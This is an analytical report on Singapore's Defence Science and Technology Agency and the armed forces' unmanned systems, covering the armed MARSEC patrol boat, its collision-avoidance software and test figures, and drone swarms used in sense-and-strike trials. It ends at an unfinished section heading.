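# Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency and the armed forces' unmanned and autonomous systems

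## What DSTA does and why Singapore wants unmanned systems

The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), under Singapore's Ministry of Defence (MINDEF), develops and buys equipment for the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF). The SAF consists of the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and, since 2022, a Digital and Intelligence Service. DSTA works on projects ranging from submarines to training grounds, including unmanned systems, which are vehicles with no one aboard that are either steered remotely or steer themselves. The SAF has flown drones since the late 1980s, beginning with the Scout Remotely Piloted Vehicle, according to Chan (2025), in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing on Adjusting Procurement*. It now uses unmanned systems for many more jobs, and some of them carry guns.

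### The agency and its partners

DSTA is a statutory board, a public body with its own founding law and directors. Parliament created it through the *Defence Science and Technology Agency Act 2000*, which Singapore Statutes Online dates to 15 March 2000. The new agency absorbed eight MINDEF departments, including those for procurement, research, computer systems, and land and estates. Its tasks still reflect that mix. According to MINDEF's *Defence Science and Technology*, they are to carry out defence technology plans, acquire equipment and build defence infrastructure.

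DSTA's size is less clear. MINDEF counts about 5,000 people in the defence science and engineering community, but that includes engineers in uniform and the staff of several other bodies, so DSTA's own workforce must be smaller.

The armed services operate the equipment and know what they need from it. A MINDEF directorate plans the research. DSO National Laboratories, the country's largest defence research organisation, does much of the scientific work. DSTA manages the programme, chooses suppliers and makes the parts work together. ST Engineering, a Singaporean company, often builds the equipment, as it has most of the Navy's ships. In practice these roles overlap, since DSTA also designs ships and writes its own software.

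Roy Chan became DSTA's chief executive on 1 September 2026, succeeding Ng Chad-Son, who had held the post since May 2024. MINDEF's *Change in Chief Executive of Defence Science and Technology Agency* (2026) describes Chan as a systems engineer who joined the defence technology community in 1998 and had been the agency's deputy chief executive for operations since 2021. DSTA lists Ng on its board as MINDEF's Permanent Secretary for defence development, alongside the serving Chief of Defence Force, so the agency's main customer helps to direct it. That probably improves coordination, but it also means that DSTA's accounts of its own projects are official statements rather than outside assessments.

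### Three ways to get a capability

DSTA can build something itself, develop it jointly with a company or laboratory, or buy a commercial product and adapt it.

The clearest example of building in-house is the combat management system for the Navy's newest warships, software that helps a crew interpret the ship's sensor data and decide what to do. Another is RC3, the agency's common software for controlling many unmanned systems.

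Singapore usually develops systems jointly when its needs are specific to it. *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question* (January 2026) gives the Navy's unmanned surface vessels as an example of work with local industry. DSTA has also developed solutions with the company BeeX for its autonomous underwater vehicle, according to Nishanth P's *Special Report* for the defence publication Janes. It has a partnership with the American firm Shield AI on autonomy software for aircraft.

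The Skydio X10, an off-the-shelf drone that the SAF used at Exercise Forging Sabre in 2025, is a good example of the commercial route. In *SAF to develop "high-low" mix of capabilities*, an article in the SAF's magazine *Pioneer*, Yong (2026) wrote that the drone is easy enough for beginners to use, so operators can search for targets without having to concentrate on flying.

A single machine often combines the routes, because engineers can put home-grown software on a bought vehicle. The choice of route plausibly affects how well Singapore understands the systems it fields. An agency that wrote the code can inspect and change it, while a buyer of a finished product depends partly on what the vendor discloses. Singapore's officials have not made this argument explicitly. Their stated reasons for developing systems at home are resilience, unusual requirements and secrecy.

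DSTA increasingly sends its engineers into the field with the troops, an approach known in Singapore as "ops-tech", for operations and technology. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Exercise Wallaby, the SAF's large annual exercise in Australia, describes teams in which DSTA engineers work alongside soldiers and revise a technical solution as the exercise goes on. Ng Eng Hen, defence minister from 2011 to 2025, told Parliament that the team at the previous year's exercise had fitted an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) with a 5G base station to extend the range of communications (*Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, 2025).

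DSTA's *Accelerating innovation from lab to battlefield* (2025) reports trials of more than 20 new technology applications at Exercise Wallaby 2025, with engineers diagnosing faults and revising their solutions within days. That speed is mostly a benefit for a radio relay or a mapping tool. For software that steers a vehicle or picks out targets, it also has a drawback, because somebody has to recheck the software after each change before soldiers rely on it.

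### The case for unmanned systems

Ministers most often cite manpower as the reason for wanting unmanned systems. Singapore relies on conscription, and it has fewer conscripts than before. The SAF enlisted an average of 19,100 full-time national servicemen a year from 2016 to 2020 and 17,300 a year from 2021 to 2025 (Chan, 2026, *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing*). That is a fall of about 9%.

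Officials have often used a larger number. *SAF to do more with less manpower; set up cyber formation* (Koh, 2019) reported a projected one-third reduction in manpower by 2030, without giving the starting year. An older forecast may explain that figure. Enlistment peaked at about 21,000 in 2011, and *Reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen to Parliamentary Question* (Ng, 2012) forecast a gradual fall to about 15,000, a drop of 29%. Somewhat more than half of that drop had occurred by 2021–2025.

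The same forecast is less alarming in context, because 15,000 a year was the normal intake in the 1990s and the peak was unusual. Ng also told Parliament that, on projections out to 2040, the SAF would still be able to mobilise about 300,000 soldiers. The longer outlook is worse. Gan (2026), in *Speech by Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong Committee of Supply Debate*, warned that the citizen population will begin to shrink by the early 2040s unless the government takes new measures.

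Unmanned systems sometimes reduce the number of people the SAF needs. *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2022) listed the Navy's unmanned patrol vessels among the ways the SAF was coping with low birth rates. But a drone still needs people on the ground or on deck. Koh described four-person teams, three regulars and one conscript, operating the ScanEagle UAV from the Navy's missile corvettes. When Ng praised the Heron 1 UAV in 2012, he claimed that it provided better surveillance with the same number of people. Large reductions in manpower probably have to wait until one person can supervise several machines at once, which is one reason DSTA is interested in common control software and autonomy.

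Geography is the second reason. Singapore has no hinterland to give it early warning and nowhere to fall back to, as Chan (2026) told Parliament in February in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, and its trade has to pass through other countries' air and sea space. It therefore gains a lot from sensors that can go further out and stay there longer. Ministers have not explicitly made this argument for every system, but Koh reported that Ng had made it for warships, saying their unmanned craft would give them greater reach.

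Ng cited a Kyiv School of Economics study that estimated Ukraine could make four million drones a year, a hundred times the level before the war with Russia. Chan concluded from the war that cheap drones had let a smaller country inflict disproportionate damage on a bigger one, and that countries short of resources could use them to complement conventional equipment.

Both ministers also spoke at length about the risk that drones could be used against Singapore. Ng cited the drones that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, fired at the Bab-el-Mandeb Strait. He said a hundred of them cost about $15 million, while defending against them cost nearly $250 million.

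The policy predates the war in Ukraine, since the Scout came more than thirty years earlier, but the war seems to have changed its scale and urgency. In 2025 Ng announced an Air Force centre for unmanned aerial warfare and tactics, an Army centre called DARE (Drone Accelerator for Rapid Equipping) to spread aerial and ground drones through its units, and a separate group to defend against small drones. He judged whether a military was serious about new technology by whether it had changed its structure and equipment, and by that test the SAF was serious.

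### The 2040 plan and the "high-low" mix

These purchases are part of a longer programme, the Next Generation SAF, which MINDEF expects to take shape by 2040. The programme covers the whole force, including submarines, F-35 fighters, new infantry battalions, unmanned patrol vessels and a new generation of UAVs. MINDEF aims to network them so that they can operate together in the air, on land, at sea and in the digital domain.

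In *SAF 2040*, a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Lim and Li (2024) saw a definite trend in the plan towards unmanned and autonomous equipment in daily operations. They also pointed out that the Army has to rebuild its basic training from the ground up if every infantry section is to work with a very small drone, a requirement that receives little attention in the official announcements.

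In February 2026 Chan added the idea of a "high-low" mix. The SAF will keep buying expensive conventional equipment, such as the three Gulfstream G550 maritime surveillance aircraft announced in the same speech, and complement it with cheap commercial systems, especially drones. He suggested using low-cost drones for maritime security. He set no target for the balance between crewed and uncrewed equipment, which he called a "dynamic equilibrium" that would depend on how fast the technology moves. He reminded Parliament that the SAF does not disclose every capability it develops or deploys, so the published list of unmanned systems may be incomplete.

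### A warship as a mothership

The Multi-Role Combat Vessel is a large, expensive warship meant to work with cheap unmanned craft. Officials call it a "mothership" because it will carry and launch these craft in the air, on the surface and underwater. The corvettes it replaces set a modest precedent by flying the ScanEagle, an unmanned aircraft.

DSTA is the overall programme manager, designer and systems integrator for the navy's Multi-Role Combat Vessel, according to DSTA's *Launch of the RSN's first Multi-Role Combat Vessel* (2025). The ship is 150 metres long, weighs 8,000 tonnes and has a mission bay for eight containerised modules, which the crew can swap between voyages to suit tasks such as operating unmanned craft or providing disaster relief. Foo Ce Yang, a DSTA senior programme manager, told Wong (2026), in *S'pore navy launches second multi-role combat vessel Valour*, that the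 team has to check each module's dimensions and its power and cooling requirements. Foo added that power consumption is one of the main difficulties in designing a naval ship. Naval News' *Singapore Lays Keel for Third Multi-Role Combat Vessel* (2026) notes that the designers left spare electrical capacity for equipment that does not exist yet.

The same article puts the baseline crew at fewer than 100, with two sailors running the bridge and one running the engineering control centre. In 2019 Ng promised that the ship would need half as many sailors as a modern frigate. Whether it meets that promise depends on which frigate it is compared with. In 2012 he put the crew of Singapore's own frigates at about 70 and that of similar foreign ships at about 100, so the saving is easier to see against other ships of 8,000 tonnes than against the Navy's existing ships.

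The Navy launched the first of six planned vessels, *Victory*, on 21 October 2025 and the second, *Valour*, on 23 July 2026. ST Engineering marked the keel-laying of the third on 3 September 2026. MINDEF's *Launch of the Singapore Navy's Second Multi-Role Combat Vessel* (2026) says that *Valour* still needs outfitting, combat system integration and acceptance trials, and that deliveries of the class are due to start in 2028. In 2019 the Navy had expected the ships from 2025. The mothership design therefore has no operating record yet.

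### What "unmanned" leaves open

After several members of Parliament asked about unmanned platforms in the February 2026 debate, Chan said he would rather call them "remotely piloted platforms" because they still require manpower, only of different types. He was talking about staffing, and did not say that a person pilots every machine and decides whatever it does. He also did not address who decides to use force. Singapore's 2021 principles on military AI come closer to that subject.

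The phrase also fits some machines better than others, because "unmanned" covers several kinds of control:

- **Remote control**: a person sends the commands from a distance and the machine carries out each one.
- **Automation**: the machine follows a procedure that people fixed beforehand. Ng's 2022 example was the trial of vehicles that carry equipment around air bases along pre-programmed routes.
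- **Autonomy**: the machine chooses how to carry out a given function, such as finding a way round an unexpected obstacle, without a person directing each step.

The line between automation and autonomy is blurry, because even a machine that "chooses" is running software that somebody wrote or trained. A machine is more autonomous when its behaviour depends more on what its sensors detect at the time and less on what its designers specified in advance.

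Two further terms describe the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The difference matters most when the radio link drops or the operator is slow, because the first machine will not take the action and the second will.

All of these terms apply to individual functions, and a single vehicle has many. The Skydio drone handles much of its own flying while a person does the searching. The Army's new Titan infantry fighting vehicle will have soldiers aboard, but its 30mm cannon sits on a remote-controlled mount. A patrol boat could steer itself through traffic with a person on the loop, use software to flag suspicious craft, and have a gun that fires only on an operator's command. A reader can't tell from the label "autonomous" or "remotely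 piloted" who steers the boat, who picks out the target or who fires.

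## The armed patrol vessels in the Singapore Strait

The Maritime Security Unmanned Surface Vessel (MARSEC USV) is a 30-tonne patrol boat, 16.9 metres long and armed with a 12.7mm machine gun. The Navy has sent it on uncrewed patrols since January 2025 in the Singapore Strait, which more than 1,000 vessels use every day. Software steers the boat, while people on shore issue the warnings and fire the gun. MINDEF's *The Republic of Singapore Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised* states in a footnote that navigation can be autonomous, but that people remotely operate equipment such as the audio warnings.

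### From Venus to the patrol boat

The Navy bought its first unmanned boats off the shelf. The Republic of Singapore Navy's *RSN Begins Construction of Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vessels (MCM USV)* (2025) lists a remote-controlled minesweeper, acquired in the 1990s, and the Protector. Naval News' *Singapore USVs begin uncrewed patrols in busy waterways* describes the Protector as a nine-metre boat from the firm Rafael that Singapore took to the Arabian Gulf about 20 years ago. The Protector already carried weapons, but a person steered it from shore or a ship, according to the Republic of Singapore Navy's *Unmanned Naval Assets*.

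Work on a boat that could steer itself began in 2008 with the Venus USV. The project won a defence technology prize in 2018, and MINDEF's citation describes how the work was divided. DSO wrote the algorithms for avoiding obstacles and for keeping station close to another vessel, even during a high-speed chase. ST Engineering's electronics arm designed the overall system, including the shore control, the radio links and the perception software, which turns radar and camera signals into a list of nearby objects. DSTA managed the programme and oversaw the integration of the navigation, autonomy, safety and sensor systems.

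By 2015 the Navy was testing unmanned boats for patrols and mine detection. In the patrol trials, a boat corrected its own course and speed to avoid collisions in Singapore's waters. In the mine detection trials, a boat towed a sonar to scan the seabed, and MINDEF's *Factsheet* (2015) credits DSTA with integrating the machinery that launches and recovers the sonar automatically.

The mine-hunting version entered use first, in 2017. *RSN's Next Wave* (Tham, 2021) describes a trial on 29 January 2021 in which the Navy used one to destroy a simulated mine. The boat sailed out and launched a small underwater disposal charge by itself. Operators on shore then steered the charge towards the mine, examined its images and fired it. The job took three people, compared with the 32 who crew one of the Navy's minehunters. The patrol boat later used a similar arrangement, in which the vessel steers itself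 but a person fires the weapon.

The patrol version took longer. Koh (2021) reported that sea trials of four boats would finish by the end of that year. The boats were at Changi Naval Base by April 2023 (Rahmat, *Singapore homeports maritime security USVs at Changi Naval Base*). They began operations that year with two people aboard, and uncrewed patrols followed in January 2025, three years after the trials had been due to end. Colonel Thung Yee Meng, who commanded the flotilla, said the Navy had spent the crewed period validating the software and assessing how the boat interacts with other ships (Rahmat, *Singapore begins uncrewed deployments of MARSEC USV*). The Navy seems to have been deliberately cautious, though ordinary delays could also explain some of the gap.

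### Who built the MARSEC USV

The same four organisations worked on the new boat:

- **DSTA** wrote the command system, including the mission-control software that operators use on shore. It also developed the verification and validation framework with the Navy, meaning the method for checking that the boat meets its specification and does its job safely in real use.
- **DSO** developed the Collision Detection and Collision Avoidance (CDCA) algorithm jointly with DSTA, and its laboratories hosted the simulations.
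- **ST Engineering** fitted out the boats and integrated their systems.
- **The Navy** ran the sea trials, trained the operators and formed a squadron to run the boats.

DSTA's *Making Waves in Maritime Security* (2025) presents the command system as the core of the vessel. CDCA, which is older than the vessel, could reasonably be described the same way. A DSO researcher told Koh that CDCA drew on more than ten years of work and was an upgrade of the system on the mine-hunting USV.

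Official publications describe the MARSEC USV as indigenously designed, which is fair for the software but probably not for the hull. Rahmat reported that the Taiwanese shipbuilder Lung Teh designed and manufactured the hull and shipped the units to Singapore. MINDEF's fact sheets don't mention this.

### A patrol, step by step

Before the boat leaves, squadron members fit the gun and check that it is secure. Two people run the patrol from an operating centre on shore. One of them, the operator, sets the mission and plots the course on a screen, and the boat "takes it from there", as Tham (2025) puts it in *Navy's unmanned vessels patrolling S'pore waters*.

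CDCA combines several sources of information. Radar and 360-degree cameras detect objects on the water, and electronic charts show land and shallows. Differential GPS, which corrects satellite positioning with signals from fixed stations, gives the boat its own location. Ships also broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). This is useful in a crowded strait, but a smuggler can switch AIS off, and the boat then has to rely on its radar and cameras.

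The algorithm predicts where surrounding vessels are heading. If one is on a collision path, the algorithm computes a manoeuvre, carries it out and then returns the boat to its planned course. The operator doesn't have to approve any of these steps, so the operator is on the loop for steering. Lieutenant Colonel Desmond Ng, who commanded the squadron in 2021, told Koh that the Navy wanted to free its operators from driving so they could concentrate on the tactical situation.

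The second person, the team lead, controls the equipment for confronting a suspicious vessel. It includes a long-range loudhailer, a siren, a laser dazzler that temporarily disorients people with intense light, and the gun, which can fire warning shots or shoot at the target. In one passage Tham instead wrote that "the operator" controls the gun, but both people are on shore.

This leaves two things unclear about how the boat behaves near a suspect. First, Rahmat wrote that the Navy had validated the vessel's "navigation and engagement algorithms", but did not say what the engagement algorithms do. The term could cover anything from keeping the gun steady to planning an approach, and it isn't evidence that the gun fires by itself. Second, officials have not confirmed whether the MARSEC USV inherited Venus's ability to hold its position close to a moving target without a person steering. That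 seems likely, and if it did, the boat also steers itself during some confrontations, when a wrong turn could look like an attack.

### The collision rules

MINDEF says CDCA complies with the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, the traffic code for ships. Some of its rules are simple, such as the rule that two powered vessels meeting head-on should both turn right.

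Crossing another vessel's path is harder. When two vessels cross, the one that has the other on its right must give way and should avoid passing in front. If the boat is heading north, back towards Singapore, and a westbound tanker approaches from its right, the boat slows down, or turns right and passes behind the tanker. The tanker must hold its course and speed, which makes it predictable. On the way out, heading south, the boat would have the same tanker on its left, and the duties would be reversed.

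Large ships in the strait follow traffic lanes, and the rules forbid a vessel shorter than 20 metres from impeding a powered ship that is following one. The MARSEC USV is 16.9 metres long, so it should leave the tanker plenty of room early, before the crossing rule applies.

The rules also rely on judgement. A vessel with the right to hold its course may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other one isn't giving way, and must do so when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. A human captain judges these moments from experience. A program needs an explicit test, such as a distance or a time to collision, and DSTA and DSO have not published theirs. A test that triggers too early will make the boat swerve when other captains expect it to hold steady, while one that triggers too late will leave it waiting for a ship whose crew hasn't noticed it.

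In its 2021 fact sheet, MINDEF called CDCA an "Artificial Intelligence-driven system". In 2025 it used nearly the same sentence but called the system "rules-based". Tham's article uses the phrase "rules-based Artificial Intelligence". The change might reflect a redesign, or just a wish to reassure people, since rules that engineers wrote are usually easier to inspect than behaviour that a program learned from data.

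It covers only part of the system, though. CDCA can apply the rules correctly only to vessels the sensors have detected, and machine learning is most useful for perception. Defence Review Asia reported that DSTA signed an agreement in May 2025 with the South Korean company Seadronix on AI-powered perception and navigation for USVs. There is no public information on how far the boats now on patrol use learned perception.

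### How DSTA tested the boat

DSTA had no established global standard to test against, so it wrote a framework with the Navy and borrowed practices from other fields of autonomy. The engineers started in simulation. They analysed traffic patterns in the Singapore Strait and ran the algorithm against recorded maritime data for more than nine months. They then installed it on the boats for a first nine-month sea trial with a safety crew aboard. Later trials covered day, night and all kinds of weather.

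By MINDEF's figures, CDCA had completed more than 12 million km in simulation without a collision by February 2025, and the boats had logged more than 1,000 hours of autonomous operation at sea with "zero need for human intervention".

Foreign experts reviewed the method. Naval News names the French defence procurement agency, the US Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN), and Tham adds experts from the United Kingdom. The reviews are evidence that DSTA exposed its approach to informed criticism, but weaker evidence that the boat is safe, because none of them seems to be public and experts can approve of a test method without checking the results.

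DSTA has kept working on the method since the patrols began. In January 2026 it agreed with the Korean Register, which certifies ships, to develop a framework for checking AI-based perception, according to MarineLink's *DSTA, Korean Register Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2026). In May MARIN announced a simulation testbed commissioned by DSTA and COMMIT, the Dutch defence ministry's procurement organisation. MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) describes how the partners took scenarios from experienced seafarers and from AIS data for two sea areas, then scored two collision-avoidance systems on safety, compliance with the collision rules and operational performance. MARIN published no scores and did not name the systems.

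MARIN calls the testbed a proof of concept and a step towards certification. So more than a year after the Navy had started sending the boat out without a crew, an outside body still had no standard way to certify a boat like it. Assurance about the boat therefore rests mostly on the word of the organisations that built and operate it, though this doesn't show that DSTA's own tests were inadequate.

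### What the test figures can prove

The official figures sound conclusive, and a little arithmetic shows how far they go. The calculations here are the author's, not MINDEF's.

MINDEF equates the 12 million simulated kilometres with 26 years of real-world testing. Covering that distance in 26 years would require running day and night at about 28 knots. The boat's published speed is "in excess of 25 knots", so the conversion seems to be based on near-full speed throughout. A patrol boat spends much of its time going slower. At 10 knots, the same distance would take about 74 years, so by this measure the official figure may be an underestimate.

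Distance is a poor measure of difficulty, because ten kilometres among ferries and tankers may test a vessel more than a thousand kilometres of empty water. The number of close encounters would be more informative, but MINDEF hasn't given it.

For the 1,000 hours at sea, suppose that interventions occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in 1,000 hours is then $e^{-1000\lambda}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

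$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1000} \approx 0.003$$

That is about one intervention every 333 hours. The boat can stay out for 36 hours, and at that rate a patrol of that length has about a 10% chance ($1 - e^{-0.108}$) of needing at least one intervention.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. An intervention is also much less serious than a collision. But a thousand hours is only about 28 patrols of 36 hours, too few to show that a boat can be left unsupervised. Lowering the limit to 1% per patrol would take about 10,700 hours without an intervention. Three boats at sea half the time would reach that total in ten months, so the Navy may well have the data by now. MINDEF does not appear to have updated the published figure.

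The same method applied to the simulations gives an upper limit of one collision per 4 million km, or about one every nine years of operation using MINDEF's conversion. This limit is much stronger, provided that the simulation resembles the strait and engineers did not change the algorithm significantly during the simulations.

Three missing details make the figures hard to interpret:

- **The traffic model.** If the simulated ships simply replay recorded tracks, they don't react to the boat. That makes the test harder in one way, since nobody gives way, and easier in another, since nobody panics and turns in the wrong direction.
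- **The meaning of "intervention".** MINDEF claims that there was no *need* for one. An operator or a safety crew member who took over as a precaution might not count.
- **What happens when the radio link fails.** CDCA is on board, so the boat could presumably go on avoiding other ships. But it might continue its patrol, head home or stop, and a boat that stops in a shipping lane is itself a hazard.

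The Venus citation hints at how an unmanned boat might handle a lost link. That boat chose the best of several communication channels and had automatic "safe-interventions" for exceptional cases, but MINDEF did not define the phrase. For the newer boat, DSTA's *Breaking Waves and Boundaries* (2023) lists encryption and automatic anomaly detection as protection against cyber attack, but does not mention a lost link.

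### Two people instead of 23

MINDEF compares the boat's crew of two with the base crew of 23 on a littoral mission vessel, the crewed warship that does much of the same patrolling. The figures are accurate, but the comparison overstates the saving because the 23 live on their ship and can take turns on watch, while two people can't run a 36-hour patrol without relief. With eight-hour shifts, continuous operation would need six people a day, still only about a quarter of 23. Neither figure includes the people who maintain the boats on shore.

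An unmanned surface vessel (USV) can follow a ship, warn it and shoot at it, but carries no sailors who could board it. In a hijacking, Koh's example, the USV would probably arrive first and send back information until crewed vessels got there. The Navy's stated aim is for USVs to take on routine patrols so that its larger ships can go further out on more complex missions.

In 2021 the Navy expected to train a conscript for the USV in 20% less time than for a crewed ship, because USV operators don't have to learn firefighting, towing or replenishment at sea. It planned to staff the teams mostly with conscripts and reservists. Officials have not said that one pair of operators can run several boats at once.

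### The fleet in 2026

The Navy probably has three or four boats in service. In February 2025 Tham wrote that it had four, but Naval News and Shephard Media's *Singapore's navy starts naval patrols with uncrewed vessels* reported that three had been delivered and a fourth was due that year. The Navy does not seem to have announced the fourth boat's arrival.

On 1 October 2026 the Navy launched the first Sentinel-class offshore patrol vessel in Germany, a crewed ship nearly twice as long as the patrol vessels it replaces (Devaraj (2026), in *Singapore navy launches new patrol vessel that can combat unmanned threats*). The Navy is therefore adding unmanned boats to its patrol fleet while still investing in crewed ships. In July the Navy and DSTA also announced that they had put several autonomous underwater vehicles into operation to detect and identify mines, according to Marine Technology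 News' *Singapore Navy Deploys RTsys COMET-MCM AUVs for Mine Warfare* (2026).

The next unmanned surface vessels will hunt mines. ST Engineering began building them in November 2025, and deliveries are due from 2027. They will help replace the Navy's four crewed minehunters. Naval News' *Singapore begins construction of Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2025) lists the French companies Thales and Exail as subcontractors. One boat can survey the seabed while another destroys the mines already found, whereas a single crewed ship must do the two jobs in turn.

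These boats will also carry a gun and less-lethal weapons, and the Navy says it can quickly switch them to maritime security tasks. It could therefore expand its armed unmanned patrols without ordering another MARSEC USV. The Navy's announcement does not give the number of boats on order or any details of how operators will control the gun.

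## Drone swarms and autonomy software for aircraft

The Navy needs two people to run one armed patrol boat, but DSTA is trying to make it possible for one person to run dozens of drones. Some of its own software turns pictures from a swarm of drones into maps and picks out possible targets. For autonomous flight, DSTA also uses a development kit from the American company Shield AI. In the trials made public so far, drones searched for targets and rocket launchers or crewed aircraft struck them, but the SAF has started to test drones that can attack.

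### RC3, one controller for many machines

Robotics Command, Control and Communications (RC3) is a single interface for controlling drones, ground robots and unmanned surface vessels. Without it, each new machine would tend to need its own controller and training course. DSTA's *Driving Tech Innovations at Speed* (2026) describes RC3 as an open architecture, which lets engineers connect a new vehicle without rebuilding the rest of the software. DSTA claims soldiers can start using a new machine without much retraining or extra equipment. RC3 also has planning modules for missions with several robots, though DSTA has published little about how they work.

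The clearest account of the operator's role comes from the 2023 Exercise Forging Sabre, the SAF's strike exercise in Idaho. Soldiers programmed the drones' flight paths in advance, but the operator kept "full control" of each one, according to Teo, in *SAF tests robodogs, drone swarms at US exercise*. The drones could also track a moving vehicle. They were mostly automated, with remote control available to the operator.

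The Air Force tested a more autonomous swarm at the same exercise. A large Heron 1 UAV watched the whole area. If it picked up signs of hidden targets, smaller drones could launch themselves, fly to a designated area and search it without anyone piloting them. They sent what they found to a command post, which directed the strike.

An operator's "full control" becomes more limited as the swarm grows. An operator would need more than eight minutes to look at each of 50 video feeds for ten seconds. One person can redirect any drone in a swarm that size but can't watch them all, so software has to select what the person sees.

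### From drone images to a strike

The Army set up its Headquarters Sense and Strike in November 2020 by reorganising its intelligence and artillery headquarters under the 6th Singapore Division (Tham, in *Army moves towards next gen with new HQ Sense & Strike assets*). The aim was to put the units that find targets and the units that fire at them under one command. Captain Ang Han Wei, a reservist artillery officer, said that staff officers used to need a fair amount of coordination to bring in the equipment for a mission, and that the process is now much more efficient (Jong, 2026, in *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong observes SAF's sense-strike integrated capabilities*).

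On 9 April 2026 the division demonstrated the process to the prime minister. MINDEF's *Prime Minister and Minister for Finance Lawrence Wong Visits 6th Singapore Division* (2026) and DSTA's account agree on the sequence:

| Stage | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Coordinated a swarm of small drones through RC3 | One operator controlled the swarm |
| Mapping | Built a 3D map from the drones' images | Soldiers used the map to understand the area |
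| Targeting | Combined the sensor data and used computer vision to produce "actionable targets" | MINDEF does not say |
| Strike | MINDEF does not say | Apache helicopters and a HIMARS rocket launcher, all crewed, made a simulated strike |

The gap in the third row matters most. An "actionable" target could be one that an analyst has checked, or one that the software has sent straight to the people who fire. People crew the helicopters and the launcher, so a person is still involved in firing. An Apache crew can often look at the target through its own sensors, but a HIMARS crew fires at coordinates far out of sight and has to trust that somebody checked them.

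At Exercise Wallaby 2025, drones spotted a tank, and an F-16 pilot then located it and dropped a guided bomb. Artificial intelligence helped planners interpret the battlefield and proposed a course of action, as the division's commander explained in The Star's *Singapore Armed Forces showcase air-land integration at Exercise Wallaby 2025* (2025). At Forging Sabre that year, a program weighed the priority of each target against the drones available and suggested mission plans. Commanders then sent instructions to the drone operators, according to De Souza (2025) in *Ex Forging Sabre ramps up use of unmanned assets*.

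So people choose the plan and fire the weapon. It is less clear whether anyone must confirm that the software has identified the target correctly. Someone probably does, since MINDEF says Wallaby 2025 also tested the SAF's joint targeting processes, but it has not described any such check.

A made-up example shows why this check is important. Suppose the software examines 10,000 objects, of which ten are real targets. It flags nine of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. The commander gets nine correct flags and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the flags are correct. A reviewer can throw out the false flags but won't find the tenth target without checking the raw images. MINDEF has not published the real error rates, which could be much better or worse.

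The human reviewer also has to keep up with the incoming information. Ruth Tay, who led the Digital and Intelligence Service's team at Wallaby 2025, said it was "no longer possible for the men in the loop" to do the required analysis because the volume of reports and data had grown (Jong (2025), in *Exercise Wallaby 2025*). She was talking about intelligence analysis, not strike approval, but strikes depend on that analysis.

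### The 2025 field trials

DSTA's main swarm system at Wallaby 2025 was LOCUST, short for Low-Cost Unmanned Sense-Strike Technology. One operator controls a formation of drones that carries out surveillance autonomously. Despite the "strike" in the name, official accounts mention only surveillance and reconnaissance.

The images go to another DSTA program, the Tactical 3D Mapping Analysis Platform (TACMAP), which stitches thousands of them into a single 3D map. Software of this kind usually looks for the same point, such as the corner of a roof, in several overlapping photographs. The point shifts between pictures taken from different positions, and the software uses the size of the shift to calculate how far away the point is. Repeating this for millions of points gives the shape of the buildings and the ground.

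DSTA reports that in one hour TACMAP mapped an area 25 times larger than before, but does not give the area in square kilometres.

DSTA also tested a "mothership" drone for the first time, the DefendTex D155, which can carry up to eight small D40 drones and release them in flight, saving their batteries for the search. The D40s then search by themselves and land in zones that people chose beforehand, according to Batam News Asia's *Future of Warfare* (2025). The D155 can fly for about 90 minutes and carry 13 kg, according to Army Recognition's *Singapore Army Pushes Drone Warfare Forward with "Mothership" UAV Trial* (2025). The manufacturer offers the D40 with a camera, a jammer or an explosive warhead, but there is no report that Singapore tested the armed version.

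The numbers reported from the exercise conflict, mostly because they count different things:

- **Over 50** is the size of the coordinated swarm. DSTA and the SAF's magazine both give about this figure.
- **Over 100** is probably the number of drones that flew during the trials. NextGen Defense reported a single swarm of that size flying for 560 hours. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Shield AI, ST Engineering join forces on fine-tuning drone swarms*, citing the broadcaster CNA, gave the same figures for the exercise as a whole. That works out at under six hours per drone, which is plausible over several weeks but not for one flight.
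- **Over 200** is the number of "advanced systems" that the SAF deployed in 17 field trials, according to Yong. NextGen Defense and Batam News Asia also wrote that one operator can control up to 200 drones. That may be a design limit, since the official accounts don't describe a flight of that size.
- **Over 20** is MINDEF's count of new DSTA applications. It does not contradict the 17 trials, because one trial can involve several applications.

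At Forging Sabre in September 2025, the SAF flew 24 drones, up from 11 two years earlier. Ten were commercial Ascent Spirit drones, for which DSTA had built an add-on reconnaissance module. De Souza wrote that the module lets the drones fly as an autonomous swarm and detect "targets of interest" while one person manages several of them. DSTA has not published the search algorithm, so it isn't clear whether the drones divide up the search area themselves or the operator does it for them.

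Safety in the air still depended heavily on people. At Exercise Wallaby, planners gave aircraft separate blocks of airspace at different heights, set up transit lanes and held about ten joint planning meetings. This suits an exercise, but in a war aircraft and drones might have to change routes too quickly for meetings, and none of the published results show how a swarm would perform in those conditions.

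DSTA and MINDEF have published few results. They have reported what flew and how large an area it mapped, but not how many targets the drones missed or how often an operator had to take over. The trials show that DSTA can get a swarm of 50 into the air and use its images, but they provide much less evidence of how well the swarm would find an enemy who was hiding or jamming its radio links.

### Attack-capable drones and wider training

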